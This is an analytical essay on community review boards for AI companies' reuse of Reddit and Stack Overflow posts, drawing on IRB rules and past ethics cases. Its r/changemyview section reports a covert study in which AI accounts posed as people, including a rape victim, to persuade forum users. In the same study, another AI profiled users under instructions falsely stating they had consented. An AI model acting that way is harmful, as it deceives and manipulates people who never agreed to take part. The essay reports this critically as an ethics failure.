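# Community review boards for AI companies' reuse of online community data

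## How community posts reach AI companies, and what a review board would change

A community review board for AI data reuse is a proposed body in which an online platform's users, moderators and staff would decide together whether to grant AI companies' requests to use what the platform's members have written. Community data means the posts, comments, votes, edits and other records that members of an online community produce together. Most of the examples here come from Reddit, a collection of discussion forums (called subreddits) on almost every subject, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Moderators, who are usually unpaid volunteers, set and enforce the rules on both sites and do much of the daily work.

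AI companies want community posts because large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of human writing. Reddit alone held more than 27 billion posts and comments by the third quarter of 2026 (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). Data reuse means using posts for a purpose other than the one people had in mind when they posted them. Here the new purpose is training a model, testing one, or giving a finished chatbot a live supply of posts to draw on when it answers. The timing of any permission matters a good deal because a company can quickly cut off a live supply but can't easily remove posts from a model it has already trained. Members may object on their own behalf or because of group harm, which is damage to a community as a whole, such as stigma or lost trust. Group harm can occur even when nobody can identify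 a single member.

### From post to model

Most routes begin with the platform's terms of service. By opening an account, a person gives the platform wide permission to store, show and often pass on whatever they post. The platform writes the terms, and members can only choose whether to sign up. On Stack Overflow, contributions are "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow", in the wording quoted in ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. Nobody asks members for permission again when a new use for their posts comes along, even if they answered a question there in 2011, eleven years before ChatGPT came out.

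That permission lets a platform sell access. A data licence is a contract or public permission stating who may use data, for what and on what terms. In the large AI deals, it is a contract between two companies, negotiated by their executives. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has described the aim as putting "some guard rails" on what licensees do with the data, for the users' sake, according to Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs ‘Would Not Exist’ Without Reddit Data*. Members and moderators do not choose the negotiators or see the contract, so they cannot check what protections it contains.

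A more everyday channel is the application programming interface, or API, which lets one program request structured data from another. The same API may serve a moderator's spam-catching bot, a university project and a company building a chatbot. The platform decides who gets access, how much data each user may take and what they pay. Moderators who depend on the API learn about changes when the platform announces them.

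Some communities also publish data dumps, which are downloadable files of their whole archive. The Wikimedia Foundation does this for Wikipedia, and Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, has long released its members' posts under a Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse with credit. Contributors did agree to let strangers reuse their work, but at a time when reuse mostly meant mirror sites and research papers. Once a dump is published, neither they nor the host can recall the copies.

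Scraping, the automated copying of web pages, often happens without any agreement. The company that runs the scraper decides whether to copy posts, without asking even the platform. Site owners can use machine-readable notices to tell crawlers to stay away, and Reddit has sued two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, over alleged scraping.

European law adds complications but gives communities little extra say. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) works through the rules for AI researchers who collect social media data, using Reddit as a test case. Copyright can protect even a short post, since the EU's top court has held that an eleven-word extract may qualify. A separate database right may protect a collection of posts that the platform has invested in. Research organisations can mine content they have lawfully accessed regardless of the platform's terms, but commercial firms must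 follow those terms. It is unclear whether the research exception covers training AI models.

Public posts also count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A private firm that relies on its "legitimate interests" to process them must document why those interests justify the processing. The firm makes this assessment itself, though a regulator may later disagree. In July 2024, for instance, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training its models on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,820) for each day of non-compliance. The order was enforceable, but it came from the state after Meta had made its plans.

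### Reddit: from open pages to paid contracts

For most of its history, Reddit let almost anyone read and copy its pages. Huffman said in a 2026 interview that he might have kept it that way if AI companies had kept doing open research. Instead, he complained, "we don't know what it was being used for". In 2023 Reddit began charging for commercial use of its API, which set off a moderators' strike. Early in 2024 it signed an agreement with Google, reportedly worth $60 million a year, and a few months later it signed a similar one with OpenAI.

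In March 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into Reddit's sale of posts. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, welcomed it. In remarks reproduced in EPIC's *FTC investigating Reddit plan to sell user content for AI model training* (2024), he argued that Redditors post for discussion and enjoyment, and that the deals were a way for AI firms to "circumvent consent and intellectual property barriers". Reddit went public on the New York Stock Exchange the same month, and within seconds investors valued it at close to $9 billion. ABC News credits the AI deals with helping to bring in the money the company needed to get there.

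Reddit set general rules after its Google contract and shortly before its OpenAI one. *Reddit ends support for RSS feeds* (Hutchinson, 2026) recounts that in May 2024 the company issued an updated Public Content Policy on outside access to its data. The company said commercial firms could not take content in bulk without its approval. Huffman later said, "Commercial use of our data requires commercial terms." He also wants to stop licensees from using the data to identify users, to target them with advertising or to replace Reddit itself. Members have an obvious interest in the first two limits, while the last mainly protects the business. None of these limits gives a subreddit a way to keep its threads out of a deal except by hiding them from the public, even though its moderators decide nearly everything else about it.

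Two years later, the Google agreement came up for renewal. In July 2026 the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, in *Reddit跌超10%，据报考虑终止谷歌对其平台的访问权限*, relayed reports that Reddit's leadership was considering ending Google's access, and Reddit's shares fell more than 10 per cent in early trading. Reddit was unhappy about losing traffic, since Google's AI-written summaries answer searchers on the results page and fewer people click through to the forum. Bell (2026), in *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*, quotes Huffman as saying, "People don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit." The talks have had no publicly reported outcome. The two companies were arguing about visitors, and their dispute did not address whether the people who wrote the posts minded seeing them in summaries.

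Then Reddit closed most of the free doors. The sequence is worth following closely, because Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, documents how fast the plan moved. In August 2026 a company post assured developers that Reddit would "continue to support limited public API access" while tightening new requests. On 30 September two further posts set an end date instead:

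- 31 October 2026: Reddit stops accepting new requests for public API access.
- 13 November 2026: RSS feeds stop. These let software check a page for new items without logging in.
- 12 January 2027: apps whose developers have not registered or responded to Reddit begin to lose access.
- March 2027: public API access ends for everyone who remains.

Bots and research tools have to move to Reddit's own developer platform or to a commercial agreement. Partners with existing written agreements are exempt, as the headline of MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) also indicates. Companies that license the archive for AI therefore keep their access, while volunteers who run home-made moderation bots have to migrate them.

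Reddit has a decent argument for removing RSS feeds. A feed that needs no login is easy to scrape, and the company is offering moderators substitute alerts and developers some migration funding. Huffman has also said that researchers and universities still get data free, although according to Rijo, academic researchers are among those who now have to change how they get it. The developer Jeff Johnson, whose reaction appears in Tsai (2026), in *Reddit to Remove RSS*, questioned the stated motive. He pointed out that Reddit was already limiting how often software could poll the feeds, and asked why it did not simply tighten the limits. The September announcement to moderators drew 751 comments within four days.

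On 29 October Reddit went further and said it would become a mainly logged-in site, starting with tests outside the United States. Huffman cited scraping and advertising among his reasons. Reddit will continue to license content. Its non-advertising revenue, which includes data licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter, up 35 per cent from a year earlier but only about 5 per cent of the total. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, objects that none of this will compensate the users who wrote the material. That is a fair complaint, though any payout would be tiny. If $48 million were split evenly across 27 billion posts and comments, each would earn less than a fifth of a cent. A say in who gets the posts could be worth more to a community than its share of the money.

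### Stack Overflow: the contributors who tried to leave

Stack Overflow had more to lose from chatbots than Reddit did. Programmers used Google to find answers on the site, which they copied, but after late 2022 they could ask ChatGPT instead. The company banned chatbot-written answers because they were so often wrong, and assigned 40 people to work on its own AI product. Then in 2024 it made deals that let Google and OpenAI use its archive to improve their models. Neither Stack Overflow nor OpenAI published a price for their deal, which was announced that May.

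Some contributors responded by trying to delete their old answers, and the company suspended their accounts. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told the Associated Press that the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users, and that deleting posts was "not acceptable behavior".

The company's side deserves some sympathy, because an archive is useful when its answers stay up, and a contributor who deletes a good one hurts the next programmer with the same bug. But the protesters had no other way to apply pressure. The deal was done, the licence was irrevocable, and they had been given no procedure for objecting beforehand. Chandrasekar's figure of 100 million people is also weaker evidence than he made it sound, because most of them came to read. It would be better to compare the protesters with the much smaller number who wrote the answers OpenAI was getting.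 Silence doesn't mean agreement, either. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University and helps moderate the subreddit AskHistorians, said in the same report that most people "just have no idea" that AI companies are training on what they post.

In October 2026, Stack Overflow was still advertising "Stack Data Licensing" as a way to improve AI performance, on the page carrying its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). According to Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026), a public beta has let AI coding agents query and write to a Stack Overflow knowledge base since June 2026.

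Human participation on the site has meanwhile fallen to almost nothing. Members asked 1,304 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014, according to 虎嗅网's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), a Chinese article that blames both AI and years of harsh treatment of newcomers. A Stack Overflow vice-president replied that such obituaries "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge", in a post excerpted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). That may be true, but the decline means the company is now selling access to an archive largely written by people who no longer take part.

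### What the board would decide

A community review board would review an AI company's request for data before the platform signed a contract or shared any data. Its members would be users, moderators, and platform staff who know the contracts and the technical systems. The AI company would have to disclose which data it wanted and what it would use the data for. The board would then approve the request, approve it with conditions, or refuse it, and publish its decision with reasons. If Reddit had had such a board in 2024, its members would have decided whether Google could have the posts at all, which subreddits the deal covered, whether it allowed training as well as live answers, and what would happen at renewal. Today nobody outside the company decides any of these questions in advance.

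The idea does not appear to come from any single text, and no platform appears to run such a board. It draws on three existing kinds of committee. The name and the power to refuse come from the institutional review board, or IRB, which US rules require for much research on people and which can approve, change or refuse a study before it starts. Data access committees, used in health and genetics, decide which outside applicants may use a controlled dataset. Community advisory boards at research institutions give advice but usually cannot stop a project. Oh and colleagues propose a way to manage privacy risks without a community review board. Researchers assess the risks before collecting data and update the assessment until publication, while the research team and its institution make the judgements throughout.

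A platform would probably reply that it already does this job. Huffman makes this claim when he talks about guard rails on users' behalf, and a company that needs its members to keep posting has some reason to look after them. But the company also earns money from the deal, and outsiders cannot compare its promises with a contract they have never read. Publishing the contract would solve part of this problem, even if the board never refused anyone.

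### Who speaks for the community, and who has to listen

Representation is the first hard problem. On an average day in the second quarter of 2026, 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million visitors, about 60 per cent, were logged out, according to Rijo's *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (2026). Most of them do not appear in any list of members, but they still have a stake in the archive. When Reddit announced the move to logins, Gilbert expressed concern in Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026) for people who read without posting and would soon be shut out.

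Choosing board members by lottery, or sortition, would not solve this problem, because a lottery needs a list to draw from. A list of accounts leaves out readers without accounts, and it may count one person several times, since Reddit does not ask for real names. On Stack Overflow, the people who wrote most of the content for sale have stopped visiting. A moderator of AskHistorians has no clear standing to speak for an illness support group, whose members may have far more to fear from reuse.

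The other problem is authority. A board's decisions are only advice unless the platform or the AI company must follow them under contract, law or a charter it cannot change alone. An AI company that scrapes posts would never apply to the board, so the board's reach depends on the platform's ability to keep scrapers out. The platform would also have to accept that a group including volunteers could turn down a contract worth $60 million a year. Reddit's conduct in 2026 suggests that an ordinary assurance would count for little. The company promised continued API access in August and set a date to end it in September. Like the people who left those 751 comments, members of an advisory board could only have objected to a timetable that the company had already fixed.

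## The institutional review board: how it works and what carries over

When an American institutional review board (IRB) refuses a study, the researcher's university cannot overrule it. No group of moderators has such power over a data deal, which makes the IRB an appealing model for a community review board. But IRBs got their power through conditions that Congress attached to research money after a medical scandal, and the rules they apply still reflect that origin.

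### Why IRBs exist

In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute began recording the course of syphilis in hundreds of African American men, some with the disease and some without. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men with syphilis until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, traces the present system to the law that followed.

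That law, the National Research Act of 1974, required each organisation seeking federal health department money for biomedical or behavioural research on people to set up a review board. The Act also created a commission to work out the underlying ethics, and the commission's Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles. Respect for persons means, above all, letting people decide whether to take part. Beneficence means protecting them from harm and keeping risks low relative to benefits. Justice means spreading the burdens of research fairly, so that researchers don't keep using the same groups because they are easy to reach.

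The justice principle fits AI training well, since AI companies use forum posts partly because they are plentiful and easy to copy. But the commission was thinking about patients and prisoners, and so were the agencies that turned its principles into regulations. Those agencies adopted the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human research, in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017. The health department and 19 other federal departments or agencies now follow one of the two versions.

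### One study, from application to suspension

Suppose a psychologist at an American university wins a federal grant to interview members of an online addiction forum about relapse. The Department of Health and Human Services' *UNOFFICIAL Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) contains the current rules, which require the board reviewing her plan to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one member must work mainly in science and at least one mainly outside it. At least one must have no connection with the university, either personally or through immediate family. The rules don't prohibit one person from serving as both the non-scientist and the outsider.

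A board that regularly reviews research on vulnerable groups must consider adding somebody who knows those groups well, but it does not have to add one, and nobody from the forum needs a seat. The board may call in outside experts, but they cannot vote. A member with a conflicting interest may only answer the board's questions.

The psychologist submits her research plan and consent form, and the university works out which of three routes applies. Interviews can be exempt from ordinary review if she records the answers in a way that hides who gave them, or if a leak could not reasonably expose anyone to legal trouble or damage their finances, education, job prospects or reputation. Stories about drug use would fail the second test. If she wants to keep names, she may still qualify, but an IRB must first check her privacy safeguards in what the rule calls a limited review. Under federal guidance,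 researchers should not decide whether their own studies are exempt.

A study that isn't exempt may qualify for expedited review if it appears on a federal list and poses no more than minimal risk, which roughly means the risks of daily life or a routine check-up. The chair or one or more experienced members can then approve it or ask for changes, but only the full board can refuse it.

For full review, a majority of the board must meet, including at least one non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. On a five-member board, three people are enough for a meeting and two votes are enough for approval. Before approving a study, the board has to find that:

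- the design keeps risks to subjects as low as sound research allows;
- the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge;
- the selection of subjects is fair;
- the researcher will seek informed consent, unless the board waives it;
- there will be a record of that consent, unless the board waives that too;
- where appropriate, somebody will monitor the data for signs of harm;
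- where appropriate, there are adequate protections for privacy and confidentiality.

Vulnerable subjects need additional safeguards. The board can waive consent altogether, but only if the study poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. The waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, and the researcher should give them more information afterwards when appropriate. If the study needs information that identifies people, the board must also find that the study could not practicably be done without identifying them.

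The board sends its decision in writing. If it refuses, it must give reasons and let the researcher respond. University officials can still block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has refused, so both must agree before the interviews start.

The psychologist needs the board's approval before changing her questions, unless the change removes an immediate danger. If a study went to the full board, the board generally rechecks it at least once a year. The board can suspend or end its approval if she breaks its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. It must then promptly report its reasons to her, the university and the federal agency.

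### Where the power comes from

Universities accept these requirements because their research funding depends on it. An institution doing research with HHS support must file a written assurance that it will follow the rules and name the board or boards that will review its work. The department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) can then inspect those boards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies similar rules to trials of the drugs and devices it regulates, whoever pays for them. A privately funded study that the FDA doesn't regulate may need no IRB, unless the institution has chosen to apply the Common Rule to all its research.

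A platform can also withhold something valuable, the data, but it has a financial incentive not to. A federal agency spends money when it funds a study, so it loses none by refusing. Reddit, by contrast, would lose income every time a board turned down a licensee.

### Why the rules miss AI data reuse

An AI company that pays for Reddit posts out of its own revenue has no federal grant to lose and, unless it is making a medical product, no application before the FDA. The Common Rule also covers only "research", which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge, so improving a commercial chatbot often won't count.

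Extending the rule to AI companies would not help much, because the rule exempts secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. It also exempts research on private information if the researchers record it without identifiers, do not contact the people concerned and do not try to re-identify them. A company could therefore keep the usernames because the posts were public, or remove them and rely on the second exemption. Reddit's move to logins might complicate the first option, because the rule does not define "publicly available" and it is unclear whether the term covers posts that anyone can read with a free account.

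University researchers already use this freedom. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review which found that only 13.9 per cent of the Reddit studies it examined mentioned an IRB or anything similar. Some of the others may have gone through review without saying so. Approval also does not guarantee that a community will accept the work. The same article describes researchers who said they had ethical approval for a paper but later retracted it after complaints from other researchers and people with lived experience. The lead author apologised for distressing "the community in question".

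Complaints like those are hard to express in the Common Rule's terms, because a "human subject" is a living individual. The board asks about risks to subjects, their consent and their privacy. Suppose an AI company trained a model on an addiction forum and the model learned to imitate how members talk about relapse. Newcomers might stop trusting that the person replying to them was real, even though the company had exposed nobody's name. An IRB's criteria have no obvious place for that loss. The rule calls for board members to be sensitive to "community attitudes", but it gives the community no rights.

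Reviewers are also told to leave out much of what worries online communities. When they weigh risks and benefits, they should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", and the rule's own example is effects on public policy. The limit is sensible, because without it a board could block a study of policing or immigration just because its members disliked where the results might lead. But when a company reuses community data for AI, what it does with the model afterwards matters most. New questions on Stack Overflow have almost stopped, partly because programmers ask chatbots instead. A board that ignored the chance of a model replacing the forum would have ignored the most serious harm to it. A community board would need permission to consider specific foreseeable effects like this, and some limit to keep it from deciding cases by whether its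 members like AI.

Under the rule for continuing review, annual checks stop once only data analysis remains, unless the IRB decides otherwise. This makes sense in a medical trial, because participants are no longer receiving treatment by then. But AI training consists entirely of data analysis, so the checks would stop as soon as the company began using the posts.

One part of the Common Rule is stricter than anything in a platform's terms of service. Researchers who ask for "broad consent" to store identifiable private information and use it in later studies must describe the kinds of research, the kinds of institutions that might do it, and how long they may keep and use the material. Unless they plan to give people details of each study, they must also warn them that they won't get those details and might have refused some of the studies. If a person refuses broad consent, the IRB cannot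 later waive consent for the use of that person's information. A programmer who opened a Stack Overflow account in 2011 got no comparable explanation of AI training.

### The Linux study: whose work counts as research on people?

The University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits" study shows how much can depend on the definition of a human subject. Linux, the operating system kernel used on much of the internet, relies on maintainers to check patches, the changes that outsiders send in. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the university, tested whether someone could slip a security flaw past the maintainers in a patch that appeared to fix a minor bug. They sent a handful of patches under false names and, by their account, pointed out each flaw before anyone could add it to the kernel.

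Wu and Lu did not consult the university's IRB until critics objected, because they did not think they were doing research on people. The IRB agreed that they were not and issued an exemption letter. In April 2021, when more suspect patches arrived from the university, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman announced that he would reject its contributions and began removing earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

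The IRB's reading was defensible, because the researchers were studying how a project handles patches, not seeking private facts about the maintainers. But the maintainers had spent time on bogus patches and had new reason to distrust help from strangers, which an open project needs. An AI company could use the same defence, since it usually wants good prose or working code and has little interest in who wrote it. A community board that began by asking whether a request was "about people" would let most AI companies through with little scrutiny. It would do better to ask whose work the company wanted and what the members had expected when they supplied it.

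### r/changemyview: a review that could only advise

The subreddit r/changemyview is a debating forum with 3.8 million members, who post opinions and invite others to change their minds. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that a team linked to the University of Zurich had secretly been running AI accounts there for months. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team began with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, shadow bans had hidden the posts of 21 of them from everybody else. The bots posted about 1,700 comments. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said that if the researchers had asked, "we would have declined".

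The experiment also reused people's data in a fairly alarming way. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the team had a separate AI read people's posting histories and guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the bots could tailor their arguments. The instructions to this AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data.

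A year earlier, a university ethics committee had called the planned study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead in breach of the forum's rules. A university spokesperson later explained that the committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force.

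The committee's own rules made it weak. Its standing orders, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), provide for an opinion that may be positive, negative or positive with conditions, but give the committee no power to suspend a project. They require at least seven expert members, most of them professors from the faculty whose research they review, and reserve no seat for a member of the public. Researchers "should" submit an amendment if they make ethically doubtful changes, whereas an American IRB must approve changes before researchers make them.

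Swiss law requires stronger review, by a cantonal committee, for studies of human disease and of how the body works. According to the faculty committee's guidance, studies that only collect data on behaviour usually fall outside that law. Reviewing the Reddit study, which involved arguing with strangers, was therefore the faculty's responsibility.

The researchers nevertheless cited the committee in their defense, telling forum members who complained that it had reviewed and approved their approach. This should worry anyone designing an advisory board for a platform, because a company could ignore the board's conditions and still tell the public that the board had reviewed the deal.

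It was also unclear who was responsible. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's position that responsibility lay with the researchers, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the Reddit study only afterwards. Yet Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a warning and that the university stood by its approval. Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether to investigate the university or the individuals. An approval for AI data reuse would need to bind anyone who later held the data, including a company that bought the applicant.

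It is unclear whether an American IRB with full powers would have stopped the experiment. Reading public posts would probably have been exempt on its own, but sending bots to argue with people would not have been, because the exemption for harmless behavioural experiments requires participants to agree in advance, including to any deception. The board would then have had to decide whether it could waive consent, which depends largely on whether the risk was minimal.

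The bioethicist Samia Hurst said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that an AI posing as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category. But she admitted that, as a reviewer, she might not have foreseen that the AI would do this. An IRB can only judge the plan it is given, and a language model may produce things that the plan did not mention.

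Hurst argued that research in a community needs the consent of the "community authority", which the Common Rule's approval criteria do not require. She compared this to a researcher asking a school for permission before working there. On Reddit, the community authority is the moderators. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a cantonal ethics commission in Switzerland, also focused on the community when he spoke to Swissinfo. He objected to "willfully breaking the rules of a community of human beings".

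The researchers had a serious argument for keeping participants unaware. People who know they are in a persuasion study don't behave as they would with a real manipulator, and earlier experiments had used artificial settings and often paid participants. The bots were three to six times more persuasive than humans, which is worth knowing if malicious groups can run them too. Under Hurst's rule, the moderators would have refused and nobody would have learned this from r/changemyview, which is a real drawback of giving a community the power to refuse. But the researchers never tried the compromise of asking the moderators privately while keeping ordinary members unaware. They might have found another forum willing to agree to it.

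After the scandal, the University of Zurich said that its committee would adopt a stricter process and coordinate with online communities before experiments. The committee's guidance for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), came out five months later. It covers blood samples, insurance and secret filming in some detail, and requires written consent afterwards for any covert data collection. It does not mention moderators or platform rules. The committee may have put the promised change in another document, but applicants who relied on this one would not learn that they had to ask a forum's moderators.

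### How well do IRBs work?

Nobody has a good measure of whether IRBs protect people. GAO found that neither OHRP nor the FDA had assessed this, although the health department's inspector general had recommended work on performance measures in 1998. GAO's evidence came from the federal register of boards, inspection records for 2010 to 2021, published research, and interviews with 11 experts, seven stakeholder organisations and 11 operators of IRBs. The interviews were too few to represent the field.

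There are about 2,300 IRBs in the United States. OHRP averaged seven inspections a year, reaching fewer than 1 per cent of the boards it oversees, and had three or four staff in its compliance division. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year. OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52 per cent of its routine inspections, while the FDA put only 4 per cent of its inspections in its most serious category. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the FDA's other 96 per cent include boards with problems too minor for regulatory action, and OHRP's percentage rests on a few dozen inspections at most. In the 12 years covered, OHRP imposed no restrictions on any board, and the FDA imposed them on eight.

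GAO also described a 2009 undercover test in which its investigators invented a medical device and sent a study of it to three independent IRBs, which review other organisations' research. One approved the study. The investigators also registered a fictitious IRB with OHRP. Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test shows that a board can have the right number of members and the right paperwork and still approve a fake study.

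Independent boards reviewed 25 per cent of the investigational drug research in FDA data in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021. Some policymakers worry that boards which earn more by reviewing more studies may not review them carefully enough. The FDA gave its most serious classification to 7 per cent of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4 per cent overall. A community board paid out of licensing income would have a similar incentive to be lenient, and probably a stronger one if its budget grew only when it approved requests.

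Boards can also disagree widely about the same study. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes seeking approval for one low-risk study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted it, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board and one refused it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. This was a single study in one health system 20 years ago, but differences that large are hard to explain by local conditions.

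Since 2020 the Common Rule has required most American studies that involve several institutions to use one IRB. This should remove much of the duplication that Green and his colleagues encountered, but a university may have to trust a distant board whose quality it cannot check. Reddit would face the same choice. If every subreddit ran its own board, an AI company might get hundreds of conflicting answers, whereas a single board for the whole site would know little about most of the forums it judged.

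Delays can be shorter than they were for Green's team. The Zurich committee meets about every two months and must give its opinion within two months. That wait would matter little in negotiating a $60 million contract, but it would be hard on a graduate student who needed a few thousand posts.

Lay members have less influence than their required places suggest. A full meeting cannot go ahead without a non-scientist, but the others can outvote that person. It can go ahead without the unaffiliated member, unless the same person holds both places. In expedited review, a single experienced member can approve a study without any lay person taking part. Scientists may still listen to their lay colleagues, and a good question from an outsider may change a study without a vote, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. Users on a community board would need enough votes to affect the result, or a rule that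 no meeting could approve a request without some of them.

Defenders of IRBs have reasonable answers to some of this. A board is one of several safeguards, along with the researchers, their institution and the study's funder, so its contribution is hard to isolate. Federal agencies considered a central database of injuries and other adverse events, which might have let them compare boards, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the data would be valid. OHRP officials told GAO that recent routine inspections had revealed no major systemic problems, but GAO was unconvinced because the office had inspected so few boards. IRBs may also lead researchers to abandon bad plans before submitting them, a benefit that inspections can't measure.

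The health department accepted GAO's recommendation to bring people together to look for better measures. In March 2023 its advisory committee on human research spent a large part of a meeting on the audit, according to PRIM&R (2023), a professional association for research ethics. GAO also suggested giving reviewers mock applications with known ethical problems to see how many they catch, which would suit a community board particularly well. A platform could try this before letting the board review a real contract.

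### What a community board could borrow

| IRB feature | Verdict | What it would mean for a community review board |
|---|---|---|
| Review before work begins | Carries over | The board decides before the platform signs a contract or hands over posts, because training is hard to undo. |
| Power to approve, require changes or refuse | Carries over | The board could, for example, allow live answers but refuse training, or leave out a support forum. |
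| Written reasons and a right to respond | Carries over | The AI company gets the reasons and a chance to reply. The board would also publish its decision, which the Common Rule does not require of IRBs. |
| Expedited review | Carries over | One member could approve a small, low-risk request, but only the full board could refuse it. |
| Refusal that the institution cannot override | Needs changing | No federal grant stands behind the board, so the platform would have to bind itself in some other way. |
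| Five members, one of them an outsider | Needs changing | Users and moderators need enough votes to affect the result. |
| Conflict-of-interest rule | Needs changing | Platform staff work for the company that gets paid. They could supply information without voting, or vote as a minority. |
| Informed consent from each subject | Needs changing | Nobody can interview millions of past contributors, but the board could honour recorded refusals, as the broad-consent rule does. |
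| Continuing review and suspension | Needs changing | Checks must continue while the company uses the data. Suspension can stop a live feed but cannot remove posts from a trained model. |
| Exemption for public information | Does not carry over | Most of the posts that AI companies want are public, so the board would have almost nothing to review. |
| Risk to individuals as the only test of harm | Does not carry over | The board must also consider group harm, such as members losing trust in one another. |
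| Exclusion of long-range effects | Does not carry over | The board must be able to ask whether the AI product is likely to replace the forum or imitate its members. |
| Federal registration and inspection | Does not carry over | No agency inspects such boards, so outsiders would depend on what the board publishes. |

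## Earlier boards built on the same model, in companies and in communities

Companies and communities have both set up review boards modelled on the IRB, though not to control the sale of posts to AI developers. On company boards, employees judged their own employer's use of customer data, while on community boards the judges were the people researchers wanted to study, or their neighbours. Many of these boards could only comment on a project, and those that could stop one got that power from very different sources.

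### Employees reviewing their employer

The law professor Ryan Calo pointed out that a company can experiment on thousands of customers, and profit at their expense, without the review that a university psychologist needs. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, Calo (2013) suggested that every company studying consumers on a large scale form a small committee of employees trained in different fields, such as law and engineering.

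The committee would work from a general statement of ethics, like a Belmont Report for consumer research. Projects with a clear benefit to customers would pass quickly. A study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before demanding a refund would be reviewed more closely, though Calo did not say whether the committee could forbid it. He thought full IRB review was wrong for companies, which have to move fast, keep trade secrets and satisfy investors. He also expected some companies to game even this lighter version, and he called the idea a thought experiment.

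No customer would have sat on the committee, and the company would have received much of the benefit. Calo hoped for fewer scandals, more legitimacy and perhaps a "safe harbor", meaning some protection from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for firms with good enough boards. But he had a decent reason to think that an internal committee could help customers too. The privacy scholar Peter Swire had argued that a much-criticised financial disclosure law worked because it forced firms to review their own data practices, even though it did little to inform the public.

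Facebook soon provided a test case. In June 2014 it published an experiment on about 700,000 users. It had hidden some positive or negative posts from their feeds to see whether their mood changed, and people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, highlights two objections from the outcry that followed: users had agreed only to the standard terms of service, and the study had not gone through outside ethical review. Calo said that Facebook "would have fared better" with one of his boards, because it would have had set criteria and a record of why the study went ahead, according to Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*. He seems to have assumed that the board would approve the study.

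That October, the company's chief technology officer conceded in *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014) that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the study. He announced a panel of senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams, which would review projects about particular groups of people or deeply personal subjects, such as emotions, before they began. The Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health law centre at Harvard, published the objection that nobody could judge the panel without knowing who was on it and when it would waive informed consent.

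Facebook released more detail two years later. Every project went first to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in ethics, who could quickly approve routine work such as testing the colour of a button. The lead sent sensitive projects to a group of five with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. According to *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016), a sensitive study could begin only when the full group agreed that it had clear benefits and the researchers had dealt with the possible harms. On paper this is stricter than an IRB, where a majority is enough, because a single doubtful member of Facebook's group could hold up a study.

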